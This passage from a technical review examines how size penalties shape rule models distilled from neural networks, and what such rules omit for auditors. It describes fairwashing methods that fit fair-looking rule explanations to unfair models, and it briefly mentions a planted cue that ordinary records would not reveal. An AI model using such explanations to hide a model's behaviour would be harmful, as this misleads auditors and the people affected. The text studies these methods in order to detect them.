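Xu and colleagues call this gradient shaping, and write that training shrinks the weight of an inactive predicate at every update. Their derivation supports a weaker claim, because it covers the gradient of the activation, not of the loss. When a predicate blocks the rule for an input, training lowers the predicate's weight if the rule should hold and raises it if the rule should not. Training barely changes the weight of a predicate that is true for nearly every relevant input, so a redundant one can survive.

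The results fit this reading. Half of NeuRules' rules had four predicates or fewer, but the mean was 7.9, so some were very long. DR-Net's rules had a median of 21 predicates and a mean of 54. Part of that gap arises because Xu and colleagues tuned DR-Net for predictive performance, which led to the lowest of the three predicate penalties they tried. Classy, a rule-list learner based on description length, averaged only 2.9 predicates per rule, with a limit on rule length. Its average F1 score over 22 datasets was 0.76, compared with 0.79 for NeuRules.

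NeuRules penalises rules that apply to less than a set share of the inputs, 20% in these experiments. Ten rules that divide the inputs between them cannot all reach 20%, so the penalty pushes them towards equal coverage, which would be a poor default for an audit of rare cases.

### When neither predicate helps alone

The exchange rate compares whole models, but many algorithms add one predicate at a time. These algorithms can fail completely because they stop when no single addition reduces the KL divergence by more than the penalty it adds.

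Suppose a teacher gives a probability of default of 0.95 if exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and 0.05 otherwise, and the four combinations are equally common. Half the applicants with $a$ true also have $b$ true, so the teacher's average for them is 0.50. The average is also 0.50 for applicants with $a$ false, and the same holds for $b$.

| Predicates | Best outputs | Average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
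| none | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| $a$ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.495 |
| $b$ | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.495 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 0.05, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0 |

With any positive penalty per predicate, a stepwise search adds neither predicate and returns an empty model. But the two predicates together remove the whole loss, and a search over pairs would keep both at any penalty below 0.247 nats each. The empty result therefore does not show whether a short rule model exists.

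The gain from testing $a$ alone is exactly zero only with this balance. If $b$ is true for only 30% of applicants, testing $a$ alone lowers the KL divergence by 0.066 nats, and a stepwise search finds $a$ and then $b$ if the penalty for adding a predicate is smaller than that. In real data, the first step may therefore give a small gain, but a moderate penalty can still stop the search from adding the predicate.

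Several methods avoid this problem. Starting with both predicates and removing them one at a time works here, because removing either raises the KL divergence by 0.495 nats. Searching over whole conjunctions also works, since the single rule "$a$ AND NOT $b$" lowers the KL divergence by 0.158 nats. Checking every pair is feasible for 200 predicates, which form 19,900 pairs, but the same predicates form 1.3 million triples. *Logic Explained Networks* uses the same function as an example. The network learns from both inputs together, and the truth table then gives the two correct rules.

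### Simplifying after training

A rule model can sometimes be simplified without losing accuracy on the data at hand. *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* (2026) uses language models to write logic rules, then deletes those that don't affect the answers. One pruned program kept its 100% accuracy on the distillation data, though a rule that is redundant on that data may still matter for other inputs.

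*Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Gevaert, Peck and Saeys, 2022) combines penalties with pruning in a student trained with a KL loss to copy a frozen game-playing network. The student's predicates are fuzzy sets such as "the speed is low", each defined by a bell-shaped curve with a centre and a width. The student raises each membership value to the power of an importance weight, so a weight of zero turns the predicate off.

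Their loss includes an L1 penalty on the importance weights, with λ = 0.5. Before applying it, they divide the weights in each rule by the largest, so the most important predicate always has a weight of 1. They do not penalise the rules' outputs, so the student can remain as confident as its teacher. Another penalty makes overlapping sets more similar.

After training, the algorithm drops every term with an importance below 0.01. For most inputs this changes little, since a membership of 0.5 raised to the power 0.01 is 0.993. Dropping the same term could matter for an extreme input with a membership of $e^{-25}$, where the term multiplies the rule's activation by 0.78.

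The algorithm also merges two fuzzy sets if their Jaccard similarity, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, is above 0.95. Two curves of equal width meet this threshold if their centres differ by less than about 5% of the width. Merging reduces the number of distinct predicates and leaves the number of literals unchanged.

On CartPole, two rules were enough to nearly match the teacher's reward, and pruning removed one of the four inputs. On MountainCar, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, two rules that tested only the car's velocity did as well as the teacher. These rules used only two of the three actions. For LunarLander, Gevaert and colleagues first removed two of the eight inputs by hand. Four rules then matched the teacher's reward in about half of the runs, and six did so more consistently. Reward does not measure how often the student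 and teacher chose the same action.

One can also remove whole rules. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, fitted a decision tree to a network's predictions, turned its branches into rules, and compared ways of choosing which to keep:

| Selection | Breast cancer: rules | Accuracy | Diabetes: rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 94% | – | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 14 | 89% | 31 | 72% |
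| Removing up to three rules and testing | 11 | 92% | 28 | 73% |
| Feature importance, then testing | 5 | 90% | 11 | 66% |
| Shapley values | 4 | 92% | 8 | 73% |

A rule's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that rule is added to the model, taken over every order in which the rules can be added. Shapley values handle two cases that single removals get wrong. If two rules are duplicates, removing either changes nothing, so both look useless, but Shapley values split the credit between them. In the "exactly one" example, each predicate likewise gets half of the 0.495 nats. Computing exact values means evaluating every subset of the rules, and 31 rules have about 2.1 billion subsets, so larger problems need an approximation.

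The accuracy gains are less impressive than they look. The breast-cancer scores for single removals all correspond to whole numbers of cases out of 171, which is 30% of the dataset, so Alsowail and colleagues probably chose the rules on the same test cases they used for the final result. The rise from 89% to 92% amounts to about five patients, and the removal experiments alone tried 469 combinations.

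Selecting rules by accuracy also reduces fidelity to the network, because it removes rules that reproduce the network's mistakes. For an audit, the same procedure should remove a rule only if doing so raises the average KL divergence from the network by less than the penalty for keeping the rule.

### Correlated predicates and unstable choices

Suppose "was charged a late fee" holds for almost the same applicants as "missed a payment". Either predicate alone lowers the KL divergence by about 0.28 nats, but once one is in the model, adding the other lowers it by almost nothing. With a penalty on each predicate, the model keeps only one of them, and changing a few applicants in the transfer set may change which one.

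The penalties have different effects when two predicates are exact duplicates. Under a count-based penalty, only one is kept, and the choice is arbitrary. The L1 penalty is the same whether one predicate has a weight of 3 or both have weights of 1.5, so the result depends on where training started. The entropy penalty favours using a single predicate, because splitting the weight evenly between the two adds 0.69λ.

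Barbiero and colleagues measured how often the same concepts appeared in the rules across five training runs on different parts of the data. When classifying countries as democracies, their networks were 94.5% accurate with a standard error of 0.5 points, but concept consistency was 46%. Consistency was 29% on intensive-care data and 100% on telling odd digits from even ones, where every digit matters and none can replace another. Similar accuracy across runs therefore does not show that the runs selected the same predicates.

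With a frozen teacher, changes in which predicates are selected come only from the transfer set and the student's training, so they are easy to measure. One can resample the transfer set 100 times, refit the rules and count how often each predicate appears. If "missed a payment" appears in 55 models and "late fee" in the other 45, readers should treat them as interchangeable. One can also swap each selected predicate for its best substitute and report how much the KL divergence rises.

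### Choosing and reporting λ

λ has to be chosen on held-out inputs that the teacher has labelled, because the loss on the fitting data is always lowest when λ is zero. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate Circuit* (2026) does this carefully. It chooses one penalty on a held-out fifth of the fitting data, chooses another penalty and two thresholds on a separate validation set, and uses the test set only for reporting. It also states which steps depend on the random seed. However, an auditor should not copy its practice of fitting only on examples that the teacher classified correctly, because the rules then never train on the teacher's mistakes.

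Selecting the model with the lowest held-out KL guards against predicates that fit by chance, but with a large transfer set it may still yield far more rules than people want to read. A practical compromise is to fix a tolerance in advance, such as 0.01 nats, and choose the smallest model whose held-out KL is within that tolerance of the lowest.

Trying only one penalty can be misleading because the selected model changes in jumps as the penalty varies. Xu and colleagues varied the penalty λ of CORELS, an exact rule-list learner, trained on labels. Over six datasets, its average F1 score was 0.63 with no penalty, 0.61 at λ = 0.03 and 0.47 at λ = 0.1. On hepatitis data, the score stayed at 0.76 up to λ = 0.03 and fell to 0.48 at λ = 0.04.

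Searching over the penalty per predicate can also skip useful model sizes. If the best models with one, two and three predicates have losses of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.05 nats, no penalty selects the model with two. A penalty below 0.075 nats per predicate selects three predicates, and a higher one selects at most one. The method of Kodavanti and colleagues, which keeps the best match found at each size, can return the two-predicate model.

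A value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing what it penalises, the temperature, whether the loss is a sum or an average, and any division like DR-Net's. Reporting the range of penalties that gives the same model is more informative. In the lending example, the report would be "only $a$, for any penalty from 0.051 to 0.282 nats per predicate". The lower end is how much the next predicate would have reduced the loss, and the upper end is how much $a$ reduces it.

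## Simplicity: how it is counted, what readers follow and what it costs

A low predicate count is useful mainly if it makes the rules easier for people to use. Experiments with readers partly support the idea that it does, but they also show that readers slow down for reasons that can't be measured by counting rules or literals.

### Experiments with readers

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules, which test weighted sums of features. People answered questions about the models more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables, and also found tables the easiest to use. According to a review by Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees*, larger models in the same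 experiment led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers. The participants were inexperienced, and they found questions about a model's logic considerably harder than classifying a new case.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied several kinds of rule-set size separately. They wrote the rule sets by hand about the food preferences or medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367, because most of the others had failed the practice questions. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check a given one, and to decide whether the answer would change if one input changed.

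The table gives the estimated extra time per unit for correct answers:

| What varied | Range | Recipes (seconds) | Medicines (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines in the rule set | 2–10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Terms in each rule's output | 2–5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Newly defined concepts | 1–5 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Times each input condition appears | 2–5 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Going from two lines to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. The effect of repeated conditions was not statistically significant in either domain. (The paper's text describes the effect of lines as significant only for recipes, but the p-values in its table point to medicines. The estimates are similar, so this matters little.)

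None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, which seems to conflict with the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed them down instead of causing more wrong answers. In pilot studies, asking people to answer quickly made them much less accurate. The largest rule set also had only ten lines, so the experiment does not show what happens with a hundred.

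The type of question also mattered. In the experiment on lines, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a changed input would change the answer than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Auditors often ask about changed inputs, for example whether a loan applicant would still be rejected with a higher income.

### Where smaller was not easier

The experiment on repeated conditions held the number of lines and clause length constant, so more repetition should have meant fewer distinct conditions, but readers got no faster. A penalty on distinct predicates reduces the work of defining and measuring them, but there is no evidence in these results that it speeds up reading.

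Readers took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when each rule spelled it out. Replacing "low income AND no savings" with "financially strained" reduces the number of literals in the rules, but a reader who doesn't know the term has to look it up. Familiar concepts may not slow readers down in this way. Network engineers who read DeRAN's rules already know roughly what signal quality is, even if they don't know how the system computes it.

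Piltaver and colleagues cite evidence that a few long rules are harder to understand than several short ones of the same total size. So DR-Net's few long rules could be harder to read than its competitor's many short ones, even though they contain fewer literals in total.

A total also doesn't measure how much of the model a reader needs for a typical case. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), a survey with 98 questions and 69 respondents, supported measures that weight the depth of a tree's leaves. The same idea applies to rule lists. Suppose five one-literal rules never overlap, and one of them covers 60% of applicants while the others cover 10% each. Changing their order doesn't affect the outputs or the total of five literals, but a reader checks an average of 2.0 conditions per applicant if the common rule comes first and 4.0 if it comes last.

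Readers may also prefer longer rules. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018), 390 people made nearly 3,000 judgments about rules from four domains. They showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two domains they preferred longer ones.

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured plausibility, or how readily people accept a rule as an explanation. They distinguish this from comprehensibility, which they define by how few mistakes people make when applying the model to new cases. A model that always predicts the most common class is easy to apply, but few people would accept it as an explanation.

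They relate the preference for longer rules to known biases such as the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge "A and B" more likely than "A" alone. This gives auditors a reason to distrust ratings of how convincing a rule seems. Adding "and has a temporary job" might make a rule about missed payments more persuasive even if the network ignores employment. A better test is to ask readers to predict the network's outputs on new inputs, which requires rules that are both usable and faithful to those outputs.

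### How to read a size-fidelity curve

Once the unit of size is fixed, one can plot the lowest average KL divergence against the number of predicates. Each point should come from the best student of that size, refitted from scratch. Deleting predicates from one large model without refitting the rest would overstate the lowest divergence that small models can reach.

The drop from one point to the next is the fidelity gained by adding one predicate. On the transfer set, the true curve cannot rise with more predicates, because a student allowed five predicates can use only four. If a measured curve rises there, the search has missed a better student. On held-out inputs, a rise can also mean that the extra predicate fits a chance pattern.

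The table gives made-up curves for two teachers, with the average KL in nats:

| Predicates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 0.400 | 0.120 | 0.070 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.047 |
| Teacher B | 0.400 | 0.330 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0 |

The four-predicate students of teachers A and B both have a loss of 0.050 nats, so a report that gave only those students would not distinguish the two cases. Halving the number of predicates would add only 0.020 nats for teacher A but 0.200 for teacher B. A fifth predicate would barely reduce the loss for A but would remove most of the remaining loss for B.

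A chosen penalty λ is no more informative by itself. At λ = 0.06 nats per predicate, training selects one predicate for A and four for B. At λ = 0.003, it selects four for A and six for B. A student with four predicates may therefore come from a complicated teacher with a high penalty or a simple teacher with a low one.

Accuracy curves can have a different shape, because adding a predicate can make the student copy more of the network's mistakes. Suppose a one-predicate student agrees with the network on 90 of 100 applicants. The other ten have short credit histories, and the network is right about three of them and wrong about seven. With only two classes, the student is right about those seven. Adding a predicate for short histories raises agreement from 90% to 100% but lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Someone who chose the size by accuracy would stop at one predicate and miss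 a feature the network uses.

The slope also does not show how much a loss of fidelity matters to a reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested explanations of an AI's decisions about time series at four levels of correctness. Fourteen participants could describe the AI's decision rule at 100% correctness and 17 at 85%, but only 4 could at 70% and 2 at 55%. The explanations were not rule models, and a description could count as correct just for mentioning "peaks", so the exact levels may not carry over. Still, the sharp drop suggests that the same loss of fidelity can be harmless at one point on the curve and make the explanation nearly useless at another.

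### Bern2Edge: fewer rules, but weighted sums inside them

*Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first distils a network into a smaller one, using a loss that combines true labels and a forward KL term towards the teacher. It then extracts compact rules from the smaller network.

The smaller network uses Bernstein polynomials as its activation functions. These are smooth curves whose turning points follow directly from the learned coefficients. The extraction method divides each first-layer neuron's input range at these points and at the points of a regular grid. A condition in a rule has the form

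$$z_{\text{low}} \le \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + \beta \le z_{\text{high}}$$

which means that a weighted sum of the features lies in one interval. A greedy search then selects rules that cover many new cases, with one penalty for overlap between rules of the same class and another for conflicts between classes. A decision tree of depth four or less handles inputs that no rule covers.

On telescope data with ten features and two classes, the method gave these averages over five splits. ECLAIRE is an earlier method that extracts rules from a network's intermediate layers.

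| Method | Overlap penalty | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLAIRE | – | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, no distillation | 0.1 | 46 | 1.84 | 84.2% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, distilled | 0.1 | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, no distillation | 0.5 | 24 | 1.81 | 82.9% | 94.3% |
| Bern2Edge, distilled | 0.5 | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

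Distillation made almost no difference to the number of rules, and Gamal El-Din and colleagues conclude that the compactness comes mainly from the shape of the activation functions. The results are better evidence that distillation is not the main source of the compactness than that the activation functions are. The search allowed at most two conditions per rule, so the average number of conditions could not exceed two whatever the activation functions were. The comparison between the distilled and undistilled networks is also slightly uneven, because the undistilled network had an extra hidden layer.

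Counting conditions understates how complicated Bern2Edge's rules are, because each condition can combine up to three weighted features and set two limits on their sum. The 44 distilled rules contain about 82 conditions and up to 246 weighted features, while ECLAIRE's rules contain about 1,500 conditions. ECLAIRE's rules are therefore about 18 times larger by conditions, but may be only six times larger by features if each of their conditions tests one feature. None of these counts includes the arithmetic a reader has to do to check a weighted sum.

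The fidelity figures compare the rules with the network they came from, so for the distilled versions they do not directly measure agreement with the original teacher. If the smaller network agreed with its teacher on 95% of inputs and the rules agreed with the smaller network on 94.6%, the rules could agree with the teacher on as few as 89.6%.

Raising the overlap penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 removed 20 rules from the distilled version and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points, but raised its fidelity by 2.8 points. Lower coverage may partly explain the gain in fidelity. If fidelity is measured only on inputs that a rule covers, stricter rule selection can raise it by leaving difficult inputs to the tree.

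Results on a dataset of adults' incomes show how coverage can fall along with size. At the lowest penalties in a joint sweep, there were 53 rules, which covered 94.0% of test cases. At the highest, there were 36 rules, which covered 80.7%. The tree therefore had to handle 19.3% of cases instead of 6.0%, but the rule count leaves it out. Total accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.5%, so the smaller set looks better on both rule count and accuracy. (The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, however. With 53 rules, they imply that the tree was right on only about a third of its cases, although there are just two classes.)

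A fair size-fidelity curve for this system would include the tree in the size and measure fidelity on all inputs.

### NeSyFOLD: a sparser network gives shorter rules

The network itself can also be trained to make short rules possible. *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) keeps an image network up to its last convolutional layer and replaces everything after it with an ordered list of rules, which may have exceptions. Each predicate in the rules is true when a particular filter in that layer responds to the image above a threshold. An algorithm then labels the filters with the objects they respond to most, which gives rules such as "IF bathtub AND NOT bed THEN bathroom".

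Padalkar and colleagues applied the method to ordinary networks and to the same networks after 50 more epochs of sparse training, which concentrates each class on a few filters. Each cell gives the result without and then with sparse training:

| Images | Fidelity | Distinct predicates | Total predicates in rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms and bedrooms | 0.93 → 0.93 | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 |
| Desert roads, forest roads and streets | 0.94 → 0.92 | 16 → 6 | 26 → 7 |
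| Five kinds of room | 0.67 → 0.70 | 56 → 12 | 131 → 30 |
| Ten kinds of room | 0.46 → 0.49 | 84 → 36 | 131 → 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 0.75 → 0.85 | 206 → 58 | 418 → 99 |
| Mean of all seven datasets | 0.78 → 0.80 | 63 → 20 | 120 → 36 |

On average, the rules shrank by 70% and fidelity rose slightly. The gain on traffic signs is uncertain because fidelity there had a standard deviation of 0.13 over five runs. Padalkar and colleagues suggest that sparse training helps because converting a filter's response to true or false loses less information when the filter responds to something narrower.

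Sparse training changes the teacher, so these results do not show that a given frozen network can be described with 70% fewer predicates. The shorter rules describe the retrained network, which may make different decisions from the original. An auditor examining a network already in use would need to compare the shorter rules with that network's outputs. Sparse training may be a good option for a developer who can still retrain the network before putting it into use.

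The paper measures interpretability by the total number of predicates in the rules, citing a companion study by Lage's group. The reader experiments described above support this only in part, since more lines slowed readers but did not make them less accurate, and new concepts mattered more. Here, readers also have to understand the labels. A filter that responds to several things gets a compound label such as "cabinets1 door1". With sparse training, labels contained fewer objects and the filters matched their labels more often, which is an improvement for readers that a predicate count does not measure.

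### When simplicity costs fidelity

If the student can assign any distribution to each combination of predicate values, removing a predicate leaves the lowest KL divergence it can reach unchanged when, for each combination of the remaining predicates, the teacher's average output is the same whether the removed predicate is true or false. Otherwise, the lowest KL divergence rises. The increase depends on both the teacher and the transfer set.

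A complicated network can behave simply on the available data. This probably explains why the breast-cancer rules of Kodavanti and colleagues could shrink so much without losing agreement on ordinary cases.

Rules can also be cut without loss because the original set contained unnecessary ones. The pruning algorithm in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering* removed an average of 8.8 of the rules that GPT-4o had written for one operation, but it often removed nothing from Gemini-3's output. A large percentage reduction may therefore reflect an original set with many unnecessary rules, and does not by itself show that the final model is small.

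The algorithm also shows how deleting rules that are individually redundant can change the model's answers. It tests each rule by removing it from the full set, marks it as redundant if the answers stay the same, and deletes all the marked rules at the end. If two rules are duplicates, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the algorithm marks and deletes both. Deleting each redundant rule before testing the next would avoid this.

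In other cases, every predicate carries information that the rest cannot supply. Take a teacher that is certain of its answer and says "yes" when at least five of nine binary inputs are 1. If all patterns are equally common, the best students that see fewer inputs perform as follows:

| Inputs the student can test | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average KL (nats) | 0 | 0.190 | 0.308 | 0.393 | 0.461 |
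| Agreement | 100% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

When exactly four of the student's eight inputs are 1, the answer depends on the missing ninth input. This happens for 27.3% of patterns, and the student is wrong on half of these. A better search or choice of rules cannot prevent these errors. If the ninth input always had the same value as one of the others, removing it would cause no errors.

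Removing one of the eight inputs adds 0.118 nats to the KL divergence but leaves agreement unchanged. The student with seven inputs is unsure about twice as many patterns, but for each of them one answer is three times as likely as the other, so it makes the same number of mistakes. Someone who looked only at agreement would conclude that the eighth input was redundant, although removing it makes the student's probabilities noticeably worse.

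## What a compact rule set leaves out first

A size penalty tends to remove the network's behaviour on rare inputs from the rule set before its behaviour on common ones, even if the rare behaviour is much more extreme. Training balances the penalty for each predicate against how much the predicate reduces the average KL divergence, and rare inputs count for less in that average.

### A cue on one input in a thousand

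Suppose a network gives nearly every loan applicant a default probability of 0.05, but a cue on 0.1% of applications, such as a certain employer code, raises it to 0.99. A rule model that does not test for the cue does best by giving everyone the average, 0.051. The KL divergence on an application with the cue is then 2.89 nats. But only one application in a thousand has the cue, so adding a predicate to detect it lowers the average KL by 0.0029 nats. If the penalty for adding a predicate is larger than that, the rule model leaves it out and still agrees with the network on 99.9% of applications.

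A stronger cue would hardly help. If it made the network completely certain of default, the gain would be 0.0030 nats. How often the cue occurs matters far more:

| Share of inputs with the cue | Fall in average KL from testing for it (nats) | Agreement without the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.0003 | 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 0.0029 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.028 | 99% |
| 10% | 0.228 | 90% |

Another predicate splits applicants into two equal groups, to which the network gives default probabilities of 0.03 and 0.07. It lowers the average KL by 0.0043 nats. With a penalty of 0.0035 per predicate, training keeps this predicate, which separates two kinds of low-risk applicant, and drops the one that changes the prediction from very likely repayment to almost certain default.

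If the cue takes three literals to describe, a penalty of 0.001 nats per literal is enough to remove it. Choosing the smallest model within 0.01 nats of the best one would remove it too.

The transfer set may also contain no example of the cue. This happens 37% of the time with 1,000 randomly chosen applications, and it takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one with the cue. If the cue is absent, adding the predicate does not lower the loss, so training does not favor including it even without a penalty on predicates. Someone who planted a cue in a network would probably choose one that never occurs in ordinary records, and then no number of ordinary records would reveal it.

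### Groups that a simple model copies less well

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured whether simple models copy a teacher equally well for different groups of people. They trained a neural network and a logistic regression on each of four datasets and tested four explanation methods on both. Two of the methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one prediction at a time. The other two fit a single model to all the data: an additive model and a small decision tree. The tree is the closest to a rule list, and the table gives its results in percentage points of agreement:

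| Prediction | Groups | Network: worst group's shortfall from the average | Network: mean difference between groups | Logistic regression: mean difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | sex | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Passing the bar exam | race (five groups) | 11.5 | 7.4 | 2.8 |
| Death in intensive care | sex | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Reoffending | race (two groups) | 0.9 | 2.3 | 0.1 |

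LIME had the largest shortfall, 21.4 points, on the bar exam data. That test set has about 2,000 people in five groups, so some groups are probably small. The worst of several noisy figures also tends to look bad even without a real difference. But the tree's shortfall of 11.5 points had a standard deviation of only 2.7 over five runs, so noise is unlikely to explain all of it.

A compact rule set can copy the network less well for a larger group than for a smaller one, as the tree did on the income data. With two groups, the worse group's shortfall from overall fidelity equals the difference between the groups times the other group's share of the data. Here the shortfall was 1.1 and the difference was 3.4, so the better-copied group made up about a third of the data. Rarity is therefore only one reason for these gaps. A group can also be harder to copy because the network treats its members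 in a more complicated way.

The experiments give some evidence that simplicity widens the gaps. LIME and SHAP explanations that used fewer features had larger gaps, but the pattern was less clear for trees.

*Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested six local methods on three datasets and found similar differences between groups, which were more likely when the model being explained was complex and non-linear. In *Faithful to What?*, a linear stand-in for a network that predicts house prices had a fidelity score of about 0.65 on ordinary test data and on high-income areas, but 0.289 on the lowest-income areas. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) found the same problem in a logistic model fitted around a single input, which matched its target less closely near that input than farther away. Most of the sampled points lay farther away, so the average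 hid the poorer match.

A rule model can agree with the network equally often in every group and still mislead an auditor about how the network treats those groups. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 50% of women. A rule model disagrees with it on 5% of each group, rejecting men the network approves and approving women the network rejects. The rule model then approves 55% of both groups, so the network's ten-point gap disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the rule model's gap differs from the network's by the difference between the two groups' average errors, where errors in opposite directions have opposite signs.

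### Fairwashing

A company that wants an unfair model to look fair can search for such a rule list on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, built an algorithm that does this, called LaundryML. It scores each rule list by

$$(1-\beta)\times\text{disagreement} + \beta\times\text{unfairness} + \lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

where unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. The algorithm lists many good candidates instead of one, and the company can pick whichever suits it. For each of two datasets, Aïvodji and colleagues generated 50 lists at each of 12 settings. They kept those at most half as unfair as the original model and chose the one with the highest agreement.

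The original models were random forests. On income data, the forest had an unfairness of 0.13, while the chosen rule list had an unfairness of 0.058 and agreed with the forest on 90.8% of people. A separate auditing tool ranked sex as the second most influential feature in the forest but the least influential in the list. On reoffending data, unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080, but agreement was only 74.8%, which should make an auditor suspicious. Both agreement figures are for the same people the algorithm used to fit the lists.

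A follow-up study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), removed both limitations by using four kinds of original model, including neural networks, and also testing the stand-ins on new people. The table gives the results for logistic regression stand-ins that were at most half as unfair as the original. Each agreement figure is the lowest across all the original models and four definitions of unfairness.

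| Data | Neural network's gap in favourable predictions | Agreement of the fairer stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | over 92% |
| Bank marketing | 0.09 | over 96% |
| Reoffending | 0.28 | over 81% |
| Credit default | 0.03 | over 90% |

The credit default result is not very informative because there was little unfairness to hide. On the other datasets, the stand-ins hid a substantial gap. They did about as well on new people, so checking agreement on held-out data would not have exposed most of them. They also transferred between models. In the income data, one agreed with the neural network it was fitted to on 95% of people, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%.

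These results are less surprising given how few decisions have to change. If the smaller group makes up a share $w$ of applicants and approval rates differ by $\delta$, changing a share $w\delta$ of all decisions can close the gap. For a group of 5% and a gap of 20 percentage points, that is 1% of decisions. A rule list may have to change more, since it cannot freely choose which individuals' decisions to change, but 99% agreement with the network does not guarantee that the gap is preserved.

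Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations mislead people. Their "black box" predicted which defendants would flee or reoffend if released on bail. It was itself a rule model, which used race and gender, so they could also show it to participants directly. They fitted three sets of rules to it and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Each student saw one version:

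| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. The students considered these the most relevant features, but the model used neither. Only about ten students saw each version, but trust differed very widely between versions, while agreement varied by less than three points. In a further test, six students could ask for rules broken down by race or gender, and only one trusted the model.

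### What a size penalty hides by itself

LaundryML rewards low unfairness, and Lakkaraju and Bastani banned race and gender from two of their three rule sets. A penalty on predicates does neither. If the network uses a sensitive feature and nothing else carries the same information, a search without such a reward or ban includes that feature under the same penalty as any other. But the penalty can remove the feature if another predicate can replace it.

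Suppose a network's predicted probability of default depends on an applicant's district and ethnic group. Half of all applicants belong to the minority, and 90% of these live in district D, compared with 10% of the other applicants.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Network | Rules that test only the district |
|---|---|---|---|
| minority, in D | 45% | 0.40 | 0.385 |
| majority, in D | 5% | 0.25 | 0.385 |
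| minority, elsewhere | 5% | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| majority, elsewhere | 45% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

Testing the district lowers the average KL by 0.053 nats. Adding the ethnic group lowers it by only another 0.004 nats, so any complexity penalty between these values gives rules that never mention ethnicity. These rules still predict the same top class as the network for everyone, but someone reading them would not learn that the network adds 0.10 to 0.15 to a person's predicted probability of default for belonging to the minority.

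Unlike fairwashed rules, these preserve most of the gap between the two groups. The network's average default probability is 0.38 for the minority and 0.115 for the majority, a gap of 0.265. The rules give 0.358 and 0.138, a gap of 0.22. They leave out the cause of the gap, but district acts as a proxy for it. If an audited company's rules show a much smaller gap than its network does, a size penalty is a less likely explanation than it would be for a missing predicate, but it is still possible, especially if the affected group is small.

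Lakkaraju and Bastani give an extreme example in which the stand-in feature always has the same value as the one it replaces. The model tests one, the explanation tests the other, and they agree 100% of the time. Omission can also happen without a penalty or any intent to mislead. An analyst who deletes the race and gender columns before fitting the rules might get something like the 97.3% version that persuaded 70% of the students.

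*Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (2024) raises the same concern about trees: an operator or regulator who limits a tree's size to make it readable may cut off the discriminatory rule. The paper leaves this as a question for further research. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of over 300 publications, goes further. It argues that fairwashing is a structural risk of all explanations fitted after training, and that such explanations cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. This argument is strongest when an auditor has only a fixed set of records. An auditor with access to the frozen network can change the ethnic group in an application, keep the district the same and see the output rise from 0.25 to 0.40. This test measures the network's direct use of ethnic group, but it doesn't settle whether using the district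 is fair, which depends on why people live where they do.

### Giving rare inputs more weight

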